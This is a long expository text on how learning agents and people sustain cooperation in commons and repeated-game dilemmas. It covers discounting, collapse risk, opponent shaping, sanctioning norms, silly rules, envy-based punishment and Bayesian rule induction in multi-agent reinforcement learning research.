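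Nhim and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by Schlüter et al. (2016), in which scarcity can strengthen cooperation. In both models, people break the norm when the gain exceeds the expected punishment. A shortage raises that gain in Nhim and colleagues' model, but lowers it in the earlier one because there is less to take and the punishment stays as severe. Either model could be right for a particular resource. In a forest with few trees left, a thief may get very little, but an upstream farmer in a drought can still open the gate and take water that is worth more than usual.

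Stronger punishment made the norm much more resilient. At the default flow of water, every run ended in full cooperation when the punished farmer lost more than twice as much as the punisher. If farmers also met one another often, cooperation could survive until the flow fell below about 300,000 cubic metres. Unequal landholdings made punishment less effective. A large landowner could be punished and still earn more than a poor cooperator, who might then copy the landowner's water use without having the land that made it profitable.

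## Repetition and time horizon

In Nhim and colleagues' river simulation, the norm of saving water survived worse shortages when farmers met often. People generally have more reason to treat someone well if they expect to meet again. Learning agents in a commons game share the map with the same rivals for 1,000 steps at a time, over thousands of episodes, but they often deplete the resource anyway. These experiments repeat play in several ways, most of which give an agent no way to respond to what a rival did earlier.

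### Four kinds of repetition

- *Steps within an episode.* An agent acts many times before the game resets, so it may later eat apples that grow back because it spared others.
- *Remembered meetings.* Agents meet again, and each can base its conduct on what the others did before.
- *Training episodes.* The whole game starts over, and an agent carries forward only its adjusted policy.
- *Stable partners.* The same agents train together throughout, so each adapts to the others' habits.

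An agent can respond to a rival's earlier overuse only if it remembers their past meetings. The agents in Gathering and in the 2017 Harvest experiment choose each action from the current picture alone. Once a rival has emptied a patch and walked out of view, the picture contains no record of what it did, and when the rival returns, it looks like any other.

Training over many episodes doesn't supply the missing memory. An agent may learn that rivals are dangerous, but it starts each episode without knowing what a particular rival did in the last one. The learning procedure also counts rewards only until the episode ends, so if shooting a greedy rival made that rival more restrained in the next episode, the shooter would get no credit for the improvement.

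Agents that keep the same partners can adapt to each other's habits, as Danassis and colleagues' fishers did when they used a shared clock to take turns. But those fishers couldn't see who fished out of turn, so they couldn't retaliate.

### When retaliation can sustain cooperation

Suppose two players repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each sees what the other did. One follows a strategy called *grim*, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. The other player has to decide whether to cooperate.

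Let δ be the discount factor from one round to the next. If the second player always cooperates, the discounted total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If the player defects, it gets the temptation payoff once and the punishment payoff from then on:

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ), which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold for δ is 1/3. A defector gains 1 in the current round and loses 2 in every later round. When δ is 1/3, the discounted later losses add up to 1, the same as the gain.

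The same δ can represent the chance that there will be another round. A threshold of 1/3 is low, because a game that continues with that probability lasts only 1.5 rounds on average. The threshold is also low for the five harvesters in the earlier Schelling table, if they all respond to a single defection by defecting forever. A defector there gets 20 instead of 14 once, then 4 instead of 14 in each later round, so the threshold is 6/16, or 0.375.

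However, the condition shows only that cooperation can last among players who already use a strategy like grim. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, a result known as the "folk theorem" (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*), so the theory does not predict whether they will cooperate.

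### Why the condition does not carry over directly

The δ in the formula applies to a whole round, including the wait before retaliation begins, whereas a Harvest agent's discount factor applies to a single step. At 0.99 per step, an apple that returns after 100 steps is worth 0.37 times as much as one collected now.

If rounds of harvesting and retaliation were also 100 steps apart, δ would be 0.37, just above the threshold of 1/3. At 110 steps, it would fall just below, to 0.33. An agent with the same per-step discount factor might therefore cooperate on a small map, where rivals meet often, and defect on a large one. Raising the per-step discount factor to 0.999 would make an apple 100 steps away worth 0.90 of an immediate one.

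Agents also have to discover a conditional strategy before they can benefit from one. Suppose two untrained agents each cooperate at random half the time, in the game with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Against such a partner, cooperating earns 1.5 per round on average and defecting earns 2.5, whatever happened in the previous round, so each agent's experience favours defecting. Once both have learned to defect, neither sees that a partner would have reciprocated its cooperation.

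Retaliation is even harder in a commons. If users punish an overharvester by overharvesting too, they also hurt the careful users and may use up the resource. The simple formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that every round offers the same payoffs. Hilbe (2018) models games in which the players' choices in one round change the payoffs available in the next.

This dependence can also help cooperation. According to *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, a changing environment can reinforce reciprocity, and cooperation can succeed even when each state of the environment, taken alone, would discourage it. An agent that overuses the resource may then face both retaliation from its partner and a poorer resource.

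### Patient agents that fight more

Leibo and colleagues varied the discount factor in Gathering, where agents can temporarily remove a rival from the apples, and in Wolfpack, a hunting game. In both, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more. The repeated-game condition suggests the opposite, that more patient agents should cooperate more.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When a wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. A lone wolf can make the capture but risks losing the carcass to scavengers, while two can protect it. Defecting means hunting alone, which the researchers measured by how few wolves were present at each capture.

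Leibo and colleagues suggest that patience leads to aggression in Gathering because the shooter spends time aiming now and benefits later, when it has the apples to itself.

Suppose an agent gives up 0.2 apples per step for five steps while it aims at a rival, then collects an extra 0.2 apples per step for the 25 steps that the rival is gone. Without discounting, it loses one apple and gains five. The table gives the discounted values.

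| Discount factor per step | Cost of aiming | Gain from removal | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.23 | +3.25 |

An agent does better to shoot than to keep picking apples only if it is patient enough, with a discount factor above about 0.87.

Leibo and colleagues offer this explanation only for Gathering. The reason for the effect in Wolfpack is less clear, because hunting alone is not an obvious investment. Still, the effect is consistent across the two games, which is a good reason not to treat a high discount factor as a cooperative trait.

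### Patience when a resource can collapse

In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) reached the more hopeful result that patience alone can make cooperation worthwhile. Their game adds a risk of collapse to a public-goods problem, and its main application is climate change.

Barfuss (2024), in *Dynamic Interactions*, analyzes a version with two agents and an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, each agent gets 1 per year if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets −2. These payoffs alone would make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

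Defecting also raises the yearly chance of a collapse, to 1% if one agent defects and 2% if both do. After a collapse, both agents get the same bad payoff every year whatever they do, and the yearly chance of recovery is 1 in 10,000. Barfuss chose these rates to reflect about 50 years left to avert a climate collapse, which could then last for millennia.

Suppose the payoff after a collapse is −5 and the other agent cooperates. Defecting brings an extra 2 this year but adds a 1% risk of collapse, which would mean getting −5 instead of 1, a loss of 6 per year, practically forever. At a discount factor of 0.97, those losses have a present value of about 6/0.03 = 200. A 1% risk of losing 200 is an expected loss of 2, which offsets the gain from defecting.

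Barfuss's formulas divide the game into three regions. For a collapse payoff of −5, the boundaries work out as follows.

| Discount factor per year | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.970 | Defect, whatever the other agent does |
| About 0.970 to 0.995 | Do the same as the other agent |
| Above about 0.995 | Cooperate, whatever the other agent does |

Barfuss calls these regions tragedy, coordination and comedy. Comedy requires more patience because an agent must cooperate even with a defector, who may well cause a collapse anyway, and a future that is likely to be lost is worth less effort to protect. Comedy also requires a severe collapse. If the collapse payoff is milder than about −4, the formulas give no comedy at any discount factor below 1.

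The agents respond only to the state of the environment, and each protects its own future income, like the lone learner on the small Harvest map. They are anonymous and can't reciprocate or make agreements, so their cooperation doesn't depend on remembering past encounters. It also isn't a norm by the three tests, because no agent approves of or punishes another.

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues found that, in large groups, the severity needed to change the type of game settles at a fixed impact per actor, regardless of how much the public good multiplies contributions. However, Barfuss, Donges and Bethge (2024), in *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements*, found that a commons with a collapsible resource can create incentives either for or against conservation, even without direct social interaction.

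### Why patience has opposite effects

More patient agents are more likely to choose conduct that brings its reward later. In Gathering, this makes them more aggressive, because an agent that shoots another gives up some reward at first but collects more apples afterwards. In the collapse game, it makes them more cooperative, because defecting brings an immediate reward but risks a later collapse.

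The agents in Gathering can remove each other, and they gain nothing by sparing apples because they can't overharvest. In the collapse game, the agents can ruin the resource but can't remove each other.

A more patient agent in Harvest should place more value on the apples that will regrow, and also on driving off rivals that would eat them. In the 2017 experiment, the only agent with a beam shot intruders and kept its territory well stocked. Patience might therefore lead agents to maintain their own territories better without leading them to show any restraint on shared ground. Testing this would require varying the discount factor in Harvest with the beam enabled and disabled.

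The kind of learning also differs, because deep learners in Gathering must learn to aim and dodge, while agents in the collapse game can choose "cooperate" or "defect" from the start.

### Two outcomes from the same game

Agents with an incentive to cooperate may still not learn to. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, studied learning in a faster version of the collapse game, where mutual defection brings a 20% chance of collapse per step and the chance of recovery is 1%. They used equations for the average direction in which learning moves each agent's policy, rather than simulating noisy trial and error.

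The agents started from 250 random policies at each discount factor. Below 0.7, they always ended in full defection, and above 0.85 always in full cooperation. In between, both outcomes were stable, and which one the agents reached depended on their starting policies. These thresholds are much lower than those in the yearly climate example because collapse comes sooner in this game, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is far-sighted here but short-sighted in the climate example.

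The researchers then changed the discount factor slowly while the agents kept learning. Defecting agents switched to cooperation when the discount factor rose to about 0.83. When it fell again, they kept cooperating until it reached about 0.7. Two groups with the same discount factor and environment can therefore behave differently because of their history, an effect called hysteresis.

Learning is also slowest near the boundary. In two runs with almost identical starting points, the agents seemed to settle after about 180 learning steps and barely changed for over 200 more. The agents in one run then moved to cooperation, and those in the other to defection. An experimenter who stopped training during the lull would have reported the wrong result for both. Early results were also misleading for the 2017 Harvest group, which seemed to be doing well for hundreds of episodes before it stripped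 the map.

Real learning is noisier than in these equations, and the noise may help. Barfuss and colleagues cite a comparison in which the randomness of ordinary reinforcement learning greatly helped agents learn to cooperate.

### Learning to influence another learner

*Opponent shaping* methods let an agent account for how its rivals will adjust to its actions. The best-known early method is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA agent predicts how the other agent will change its policy, then adjusts its own policy to do well after that change. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But the prediction uses the other agent's internal parameters, which a real rival would have no reason to reveal.

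Later methods let an agent observe a rival as it learns. M-FOS (Lu and colleagues, 2022) and Shaper (Khan and colleagues, 2024) treat a series of training episodes as one long game, so the agent keeps its memory between episodes and counts rewards from the whole series. It can therefore respond to the rival's earlier conduct and benefit if the rival improves.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode because a rival usually learns from many parallel games. With 100 games in a batch, each game contributes only a hundredth of the rival's update, so an agent can easily miss its own influence on what the rival learns. Their method, COALA-PG, adds up these small effects by crediting an action with the later returns from all the parallel games.

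#### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues also explain why this kind of awareness can lead selfish agents to cooperate. They begin with one learning-aware agent and one "naive" agent, which adjusts its policy after each batch of games without accounting for the other's learning. Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

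The learning-aware agent learns to extort the naive one. Suppose the learning-aware agent always defects after the naive agent defects, but cooperates 70% of the time after the naive agent cooperates. If the naive agent always defects, both end up with 0. If it always cooperates, it averages 0.4 per round while the extortioner averages 1.3. The naive agent therefore learns to cooperate on unfair terms.

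When two agents that have learned extortion meet, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more. Meulemans and colleagues found that further training turned their extortion into mutual cooperation. Agents could also learn to cooperate in a single group that mixed naive and learning-aware agents. In a group of only learning-aware agents, all of them kept defecting because none could observe a partner's learning within the long game.

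The group needs its naive, short-sighted members, at least during training, because agents learn from them that their own behavior can change someone else's. Training with learning-aware partners also teaches the agents that extortion doesn't work on everyone.

#### A river to clean

The researchers also tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Clean Up, where apple growth depends on a clean river. Cleaning leaves an agent less time to harvest, so each does better if the other cleans. Each agent can also temporarily freeze the other by "zapping" it.

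COALA-PG agents that trained with a mixture of partners earned more with one another than agents trained by the earlier methods did. They also divided the cleaning more fairly and zapped less. COALA-PG agents that trained only with naive agents got the naive agents to do more of the cleaning, but the naive agents also earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the other methods.

CleanUp-lite is the closest these experiments come to a commons. Agents have to contribute work, but they can pick every apple without reducing future growth, so the game doesn't test whether shaping produces restrained harvesting. The lower rate of zapping is better for the players, but the remaining zaps count as sanctioning only if they fall mainly on agents that neglect the river.

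#### Adapting within an episode

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without separating naive agents from learning-aware ones. Their agents use sequence models, which are networks that process the whole history of an episode. Such an agent can learn in context, meaning that it adapts to a partner as it plays without any change to the network itself.

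Each episode was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Agents played half their episodes against another learner and half against a fixed strategy chosen at random. Each fixed strategy set the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents had to work out from their partner's moves which kind of partner they had.

Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with one another. Weis and colleagues then removed each ingredient in turn. Agents that trained only with another learner ended in mutual defection. So did agents that met varied partners but received information about each partner's identity at the start.

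Separate experiments support the same route to cooperation through extortion. Agents trained against fixed strategies learned to identify a partner and adapt to it within an episode. The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, which learned to exploit its adaptability. When two of these exploiters trained together, both became more cooperative.

One of the two training methods that worked was a standard form of independent learning. Independent learners in Harvest may therefore have failed in good part because they lacked memory and had a narrow range of partners. Stable partners helped little on their own, since training with the same single learner led to defection.

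Weis and colleagues report cooperation between two players who see each other's every move, conditions very different from those in a shared fishery. In a commons with twelve harvesters, each with a limited view, an agent would have to work out who had taken too much, and it might have no way to retaliate against that harvester alone.

### How people play repeated games

Economists have tested the repeated-game condition on people by ending the game at random, with a known chance after each round that the same pair will play another round. Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers in which people played a series of such games, or of single-round games for comparison. The data cover 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices.

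Early experiments by Roth and Murnighan found only a modest effect of repetition. Participants played one repeated game per treatment, against a programmed opponent. When the chance of another round rose from 10.5% to 89.5%, first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36%. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that experience makes a large difference. This table gives their estimates of first-round cooperation, for payoffs equivalent to the 4, 3, 1 and 0 used above.

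| Repeated games played, including this one | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| 7 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| 15 | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Retaliation can sustain cooperation at these payoffs only if the chance of another round is at least 1/3. Experienced players seem to have learned roughly where that threshold lies. They give up on cooperation when another round is unlikely and cooperate more when one is likely. Like the agents, they have to learn this through repeated play, but they need only about a dozen games.

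Meeting the threshold doesn't ensure cooperation. By the seventh game, people cooperated in 49% of first rounds when the threshold was met and 14% when it wasn't. Cooperation varied widely above the threshold, partly because players risk cooperating with someone who defects. The payoff for doing so, called the sucker's payoff S, doesn't affect the threshold, yet people cooperated less when it was worse.

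A stricter condition accounts for this risk: grim must be the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow grim or always defect. For the payoffs in the table, that requires a 50% chance of another round, instead of 33%. By the fifteenth game, first-round cooperation was 63% across experiments that met the stricter condition and 20% across those that didn't, though it remained low in some experiments that met it.

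In games with a known last round, cooperation tends to collapse near the end, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Harvest episodes also have a fixed length, but the image the agents see doesn't show the time, so they can't easily plan to overharvest the apples just before the end.

### People in a repeated commons

Two players who see each other's choices have a much easier problem than people sharing a resource. In *Individuals struggle to learn to sustain a common pool resource*, 351 people each played three commons games with three computer partners. The partners played tit-for-tat, cooperating if others cooperated and defecting if others defected. A participant could therefore earn the most by learning to sustain the resource.

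By the third game, only about 9% of participants used the shared resource sustainably. The researchers think most failed because they found it hard to learn how their partners and the resource responded. The low success rate is striking because the incentives favoured restraint and the partners were ready to reciprocate. Three games may also have been too few, given how much experience mattered in the simpler Prisoner's Dilemma.

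Repetition without communication produces unstable investment in other commons experiments. Ostrom, Gardner and Walker gave participants 10 or 25 tokens to invest each round and let them put some or all into a shared resource. Groups that couldn't talk invested more and more in it until their returns fell, then cut back, and then started again. The swings tended to shrink over time. The participants responded to recent earnings, much as a reinforcement learner does, and meeting the same people every round did not by itself produce a stable agreement.

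*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) studied what people could achieve with promises ("covenants") and punishment ("swords"). Some groups could talk once, some could talk repeatedly, some could sanction one another repeatedly but not talk, and some could talk once and then sanction repeatedly. The researchers argue that users of a commons can often make credible commitments without an outside authority to enforce them.

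Talking works less well when each person can do more damage. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman et al., 2014), a later summary of these experiments, reports that groups with small endowments quickly reached nearly 100% of the best possible net return. Groups with large endowments also improved, but reached only about 60%. Someone with 25 tokens can do more damage by breaking an agreement than someone with 10, so each member has to trust the others more.

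In a later experiment, people harvested tokens on a shared screen, a setting closer to Harvest. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talking helped these groups more than penalties did. People who talk can agree on a plan before anyone overharvests, whereas agents in Harvest have to learn from the damage.

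## Sanctions: how agents learn to punish overuse and comply

Shooting a rival can support a norm of restraint only when it punishes overuse, not when the shooter is competing for the rival's apples. A rival that gets hit mainly after stripping a thin patch can learn to leave thin patches alone, whereas one that gets hit wherever it goes learns to dodge.

The incentives also differ, because an agent that shoots to compete gets the apples its rival would have eaten, whereas one that punishes overuse shares the benefit with everyone. Suppose an agent could have harvested two apples in the time it spends punishing, and the punishment saves a patch that then yields eight more. If five agents share those eight equally, the punisher gets back only 1.6. The group gains six apples overall, but each member does better if another member punishes.

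The agents in the 2017 Harvest experiment used their time-out beams to compete. To get agents to punish free-riding or overuse, researchers have had to add something, either to the agents' built-in preferences or to the observations and rewards the game gives them. The difference matters because we can't learn where a preference for punishing comes from by studying agents that have it built in.

### An agent that learns what its group punishes

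Vinitsky and colleagues built an agent, the Classifier Norm Model, that has a motive to punish but doesn't initially know which behavior to punish. Agents in their games can "zap" one another with a short-range beam. An agent has an opportunity to sanction whenever its beam is ready and another agent is in range. Zapping counts as disapproval, and not zapping counts as approval. The agent learns from these opportunities in four steps.

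1. *It observes.* Every agent receives a record of all the sanctioning opportunities in the group, including what the potential zapper saw just beforehand and whether it fired. The researchers compare this to gossip, or to a shared database.
2. *It predicts.* Each agent has its own classifier, a neural network that takes one of these views and estimates the probability, Ψ, that the onlooker will fire.
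3. *It punishes.* When the agent has an opportunity of its own, the classifier passes its prediction to the agent's policy. The agent earns a bonus for a zap that agrees with the prediction and pays a penalty for one that doesn't.
4. *It complies.* There is no bonus for good behaviour. The agent just learns to avoid whatever gets it zapped. One zap freezes it for 25 steps, and another within 50 steps costs it 10 points and removes it from the game for 25 steps.

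To train the classifier, let *z* be 1 if the onlooker fired and 0 if it didn't. Over M opportunities, the loss is

L = −(1/M) Σ [*z* log Ψ + (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ)].

If the classifier predicts a zap with probability 0.9, its loss is about 0.11 when the zap happens and about 2.3 when it doesn't. Reducing the average loss therefore moves the predictions towards what the group does.

The bonus rule uses only whether Ψ is above or below one half. The size of the bonus differs between the two games, Allelopathic Harvest and a version of Clean Up.

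| Agent's action | Classifier's estimate | Allelopathic Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaps | Ψ of 0.5 or more | +0.2 | +1 |
| Zaps | Ψ below 0.5 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Holds fire | Any | 0 | 0 |

The bonus for an approved zap is small in Allelopathic Harvest, where a berry is worth one or two points, but in Clean Up it equals the reward for an apple.

The classifier counts every zap as disapproval, even when the zapper only wanted a berry. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that it first learns simple patterns, such as zapping agents that might compete for a visible berry or agents of a particular colour. A habit that begins as competition can therefore become the group's rule. Learning from public sanctions is a plausible assumption, since people also adjust how they punish after watching others do it, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social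 observation*.

### How a chance pattern becomes a rule

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share 384 sites that grow red, green or blue berries. Agents can replant a site in another colour, and each colour grows faster the more sites it occupies. If the three colours have equal shares, each site produces berries at a third of the rate it would if every site were the same colour. The group therefore does best by agreeing on one colour. But half the agents get two points for a red berry and the other half get two points for a green one, while all agents get one point for a berry of any other colour. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating.

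The Clean Up version is similar. There are two kinds of pollution, and apples grow faster the more the group concentrates on cleaning one of them. If agents split their efforts equally between the two, apples grow no faster than if no one had cleaned.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and Clean Up 10 times. In Allelopathic Harvest, groups with the classifier turned more than half the berries a single colour on average, and they earned more than groups without it, even after subtracting the reward lost to being zapped. In Clean Up, groups with the classifier settled on one kind of pollution, and collective returns rose significantly.

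They didn't achieve this by fighting less. The total number of zaps stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and increased in Clean Up, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped. The researchers checked by estimating how likely an agent of each colour was to get zapped. An agent takes the colour of the berry it last planted, and grey usually means that it has been eating without planting. Bayes' rule gives

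P(zapped | grey) = P(grey | zapped) × P(zapped) / P(grey).

For example, if grey agents make up 20% of those in range but 60% of those zapped, they get zapped at three times the average rate and six times as often as everyone else. The classifier strengthened this link between colour and punishment. Agents that free-rode or planted the second most common colour were more likely to get zapped than agents that planted the dominant one. In the 2017 experiment, shooting did not depend on conduct in this way.

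The process starts with almost random behaviour. If agents happen to zap red planters a little less than others early on, their classifiers learn this pattern. The agents then earn bonuses for zapping agents that don't plant red, which makes planting red safer, so more agents plant red. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

The process does not favour the best colour, and some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. Each blue berry gives any agent one point, while each red berry gives half the agents two points and the rest one, so a blue group earns a third less from the same number of berries. It still does better than a group that never agrees, because an evenly mixed field grows only a third as many berries as a blue one.

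### What the agents need to see

The classifier takes a single image as input, so an agent's appearance has to show its recent conduct. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to meeting a child with chocolate all over its face, where you can infer the theft without having seen it. The game's rules determine when an agent changes colour. At first, when most of the field was already one colour, planters had little left to replant and turned grey as they ate. The agents rapidly recoloured berries so that others wouldn't mistake them for free-riders. The researchers then changed the game to make agents less likely to turn grey as the field became more uniform. In Clean Up, an agent can eat 20 apples in a row without cleaning, and turns grey at the 21st.

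Agents in Harvest carry no visible evidence of overharvesting, so one that has just emptied a patch looks exactly like one that spared it. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest giving the classifier short video clips instead of single images, which might let it recognise overharvesting. They haven't shown this, and overeating isn't the problem in either of their games. Their agents enforce norms about which work to do, and we don't know whether the same design would produce a norm of restraint.

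Further tests in Clean Up varied other parts of the design, with ten runs for each change. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they observed themselves earned more than agents without a classifier, but less than agents that saw every sanction in the group. An agent that sees only its own surroundings has far fewer examples to learn from. In Allelopathic Harvest, the public record supplies up to 1,600 possible sanctions every 100 steps.

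The researchers also freeze the classifier after 50 million steps (their appendix lists 100 million for Allelopathic Harvest), because when it kept learning, collective returns rose sharply early on and then quickly fell. They suggest two possible reasons. Once agents stop free-riding, the classifier gets no new examples of free-riders being punished and may stop classifying free-riding as punishable. Agents also zap cooperators by accident while exploring, and with few free-riders left, the classifier may learn from these accidents to classify cooperation as punishable.

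The exact size of the bonus mattered less. When the bonus and the penalty were both 0.9, slightly less than the value of an apple, an agent could profit by zapping an innocent rival to get one more apple. Returns dropped slightly but stayed above those of agents without a classifier.

### Pointless rules as practice

If a norm becomes harder to learn once everybody obeys it, extra rules might help by giving agents more violations to practise on. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested this with "silly rules", which forbid something harmless.

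Their agents play in groups of eight and collect 24 kinds of berry, each a different colour. A berry is worth four points. One kind is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, and from then on every berry is worth one point. Berries grow back quickly, so this isn't a commons, but as with overharvesting, the harm comes long after the act.

Suppose an agent eats a berry every ten steps. Eating a poisonous berry then reduces its reward by 0.3 points per step, starting 100 steps later. At the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, the present value of that loss is about 11 points, well above the four points from the berry. But by the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten about ten other berries that could equally have caused the loss.

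The researchers compared groups with no rule, groups with a rule against the poisonous berry, and groups with that rule plus another against one harmless berry. An agent that eats a forbidden berry changes colour in the eyes of all the others, though it can't see the change itself. Any agent can punish any other at these prices:

| Target | Punisher's payoff | Target's payoff | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
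| Marked as a rule-breaker | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Here the environment supplies the rule, the evidence that someone broke it and a reward for enforcing it. The agents have to learn to aim, to recognise who is marked and eventually to avoid the forbidden berries. Köster and colleagues compare this arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules and private individuals enforced them. The agents punish to earn the reward and have no objection to what the target ate.

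Groups with no rule never learned to avoid the poison. When there was a rule, agents first stopped punishing unmarked agents, then got better at catching marked ones, and only then began to eat fewer forbidden berries. Compliance has to come last because an agent has no reason to obey until others can reliably punish it.

The silly rule led to more violations and punishment early on. Both then fell faster and ended up lower than in groups with only the useful rule. Agents also spent less time poisoned. Some groups with only the useful rule relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but groups with the silly rule did not.

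These benefits raised total rewards only in the middle of training. Each successful punishment lowers the group's total reward by 20 points, and punishing someone for eating a harmless berry prevents no harm, so it is wasteful once agents have learned what they need. The silly rule tended to help more when there were more agents or when the poison was harder to identify, but the pattern was uneven. The later version of this work, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), concludes that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms.

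A rule against taking the last apples in a patch might help Harvest agents for the same reason that the poison rule helped here. The punishment would come immediately, whereas the lost regrowth takes hundreds of steps to show. Köster and colleagues cite a human example of a rule that works without anyone understanding it. Some groups in Latin America add ash when they cook maize, usually explaining only that it is their tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. But such a tradition has to be established somehow, and in this experiment the experimenters gave the agents their rules.

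### Envy and guilt in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues got agents to punish one another in Harvest. They put five agents on the map and gave them a beam that takes 50 points from its target and one from the shooter. They then trained some agents with a reward that penalized inequality, adapting a model that the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games.

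Apples arrive at different moments, so the agents compare recent totals, not single rewards. Let *e* be an agent's recent reward, a running sum in which older rewards gradually fade. At each step, agent *i* in a group of N experiences

*r*ᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ, 0),

where *r*ᵢ is its ordinary reward and the sums run over the other agents *j*. The term with α penalises the agent when others are ahead of it, and the term with β when it is ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues describe these as simple models of envy and guilt. Their best results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

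Envy gives an agent its own incentive to punish, even though the other agents share the benefit of its policing. Suppose one agent in a group of five has a recent reward of 6 and the other four have 2 each. An envious agent among the four loses 5/4 × 4 = 5 points per step for as long as the gap lasts. By giving up one point, it can fine the leader 50, which wipes out the lead and ends its own loss.

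In Harvest, one envious agent out of five was enough to make the apples last. Guilt helped only a little there, even when all five agents had it, but it worked well in Hughes and colleagues' version of Clean Up, where a guilty agent can reduce its guilt by cleaning, which grows more apples for the others. In Harvest, what counts as responsible depends on which apples are left nearby, and this changes constantly. But a fine from an envious neighbour comes at the moment of overharvesting. Agents whose envy was delayed did not learn to police effectively.

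Each fine takes a combined 51 points from the two agents involved, equal to the reward for 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues report that the group lost huge amounts of its reward to fines. A resource can therefore last even though its users do badly.

It's also unclear what norm the envious agent enforces. It reacts to agents that are ahead, which usually includes greedy harvesters, at least for a while, but also includes careful agents that have found a rich patch. In their theoretical account, Hughes and colleagues assume that fines fall mainly on defectors, and they give two plausible reasons why this might happen. Staying away from the policing agent may itself involve harvesting less, and policing agents have reason not to shoot others that would shoot back. A direct test would compare how often careful and careless agents with the same recent rewards get fined.

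Another of their experiments suggests that me-first motives like envy may have less to do with concern for the commons. Two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that destroyed the richer agent's remaining apples, but it gained nothing by doing so. Selfish agents ignored the button, while envious agents pressed it. Some of the Namibian herders did something similar in the joy-of-destruction game.

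The designers build envy into the agents, and the game provides the beam and shows everyone's recent rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues object to showing rewards because people and companies often can't or won't publish them. For example, a driver can punish another by honking without either of them revealing how much they value arriving early.

### Inferring rules by watching

All these agents learn about rules from rewards and punishments. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn rules by observing others, without sanctions. Each agent starts with a list of 68 possible rules, such as not picking apples where few are left, or cleaning the river when it gets too dirty. It assumes that the others share some set of rules and infers which ones best explain their behavior.

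Suppose the learner gives the rule about thin patches a 5% chance of being in force, then sees an agent walk past a lone apple. It expects agents to do this 90% of the time if the rule exists and 20% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.19.

The next three sightings raise it to 0.52, 0.83 and 0.96. Harvest agents that learn by trial and error might need thousands of episodes to discover what this agent learns from four sightings. This agent needs so few because the rule was already on its list and it can predict what a selfish agent would have done.

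Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put one learner among three experienced agents that followed five rules, in a game with a commons, a river that needed cleaning and marked territories. The learner learned most of the rules within 300 steps. By the end, it was confident of 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it was confident of were real. For instance, it wrongly concluded that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty, because the others cleaned the river so regularly that it had never seen them move in those conditions.

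Groups with the five rules earned more, and far fewer of their apple fields died. But the rules against picking apples in thin areas seemed to contribute little, perhaps because agents had to give up apples now to save them for later. Keeping the river clean contributed more. A resource that lasts may therefore not owe its survival to the rule that most obviously protects it.

In another experiment, older agents died and novices replaced them. The rule against picking the last few apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties that applied to one role, such as cleaning, disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a novice had only one or two agents in that role to learn from.

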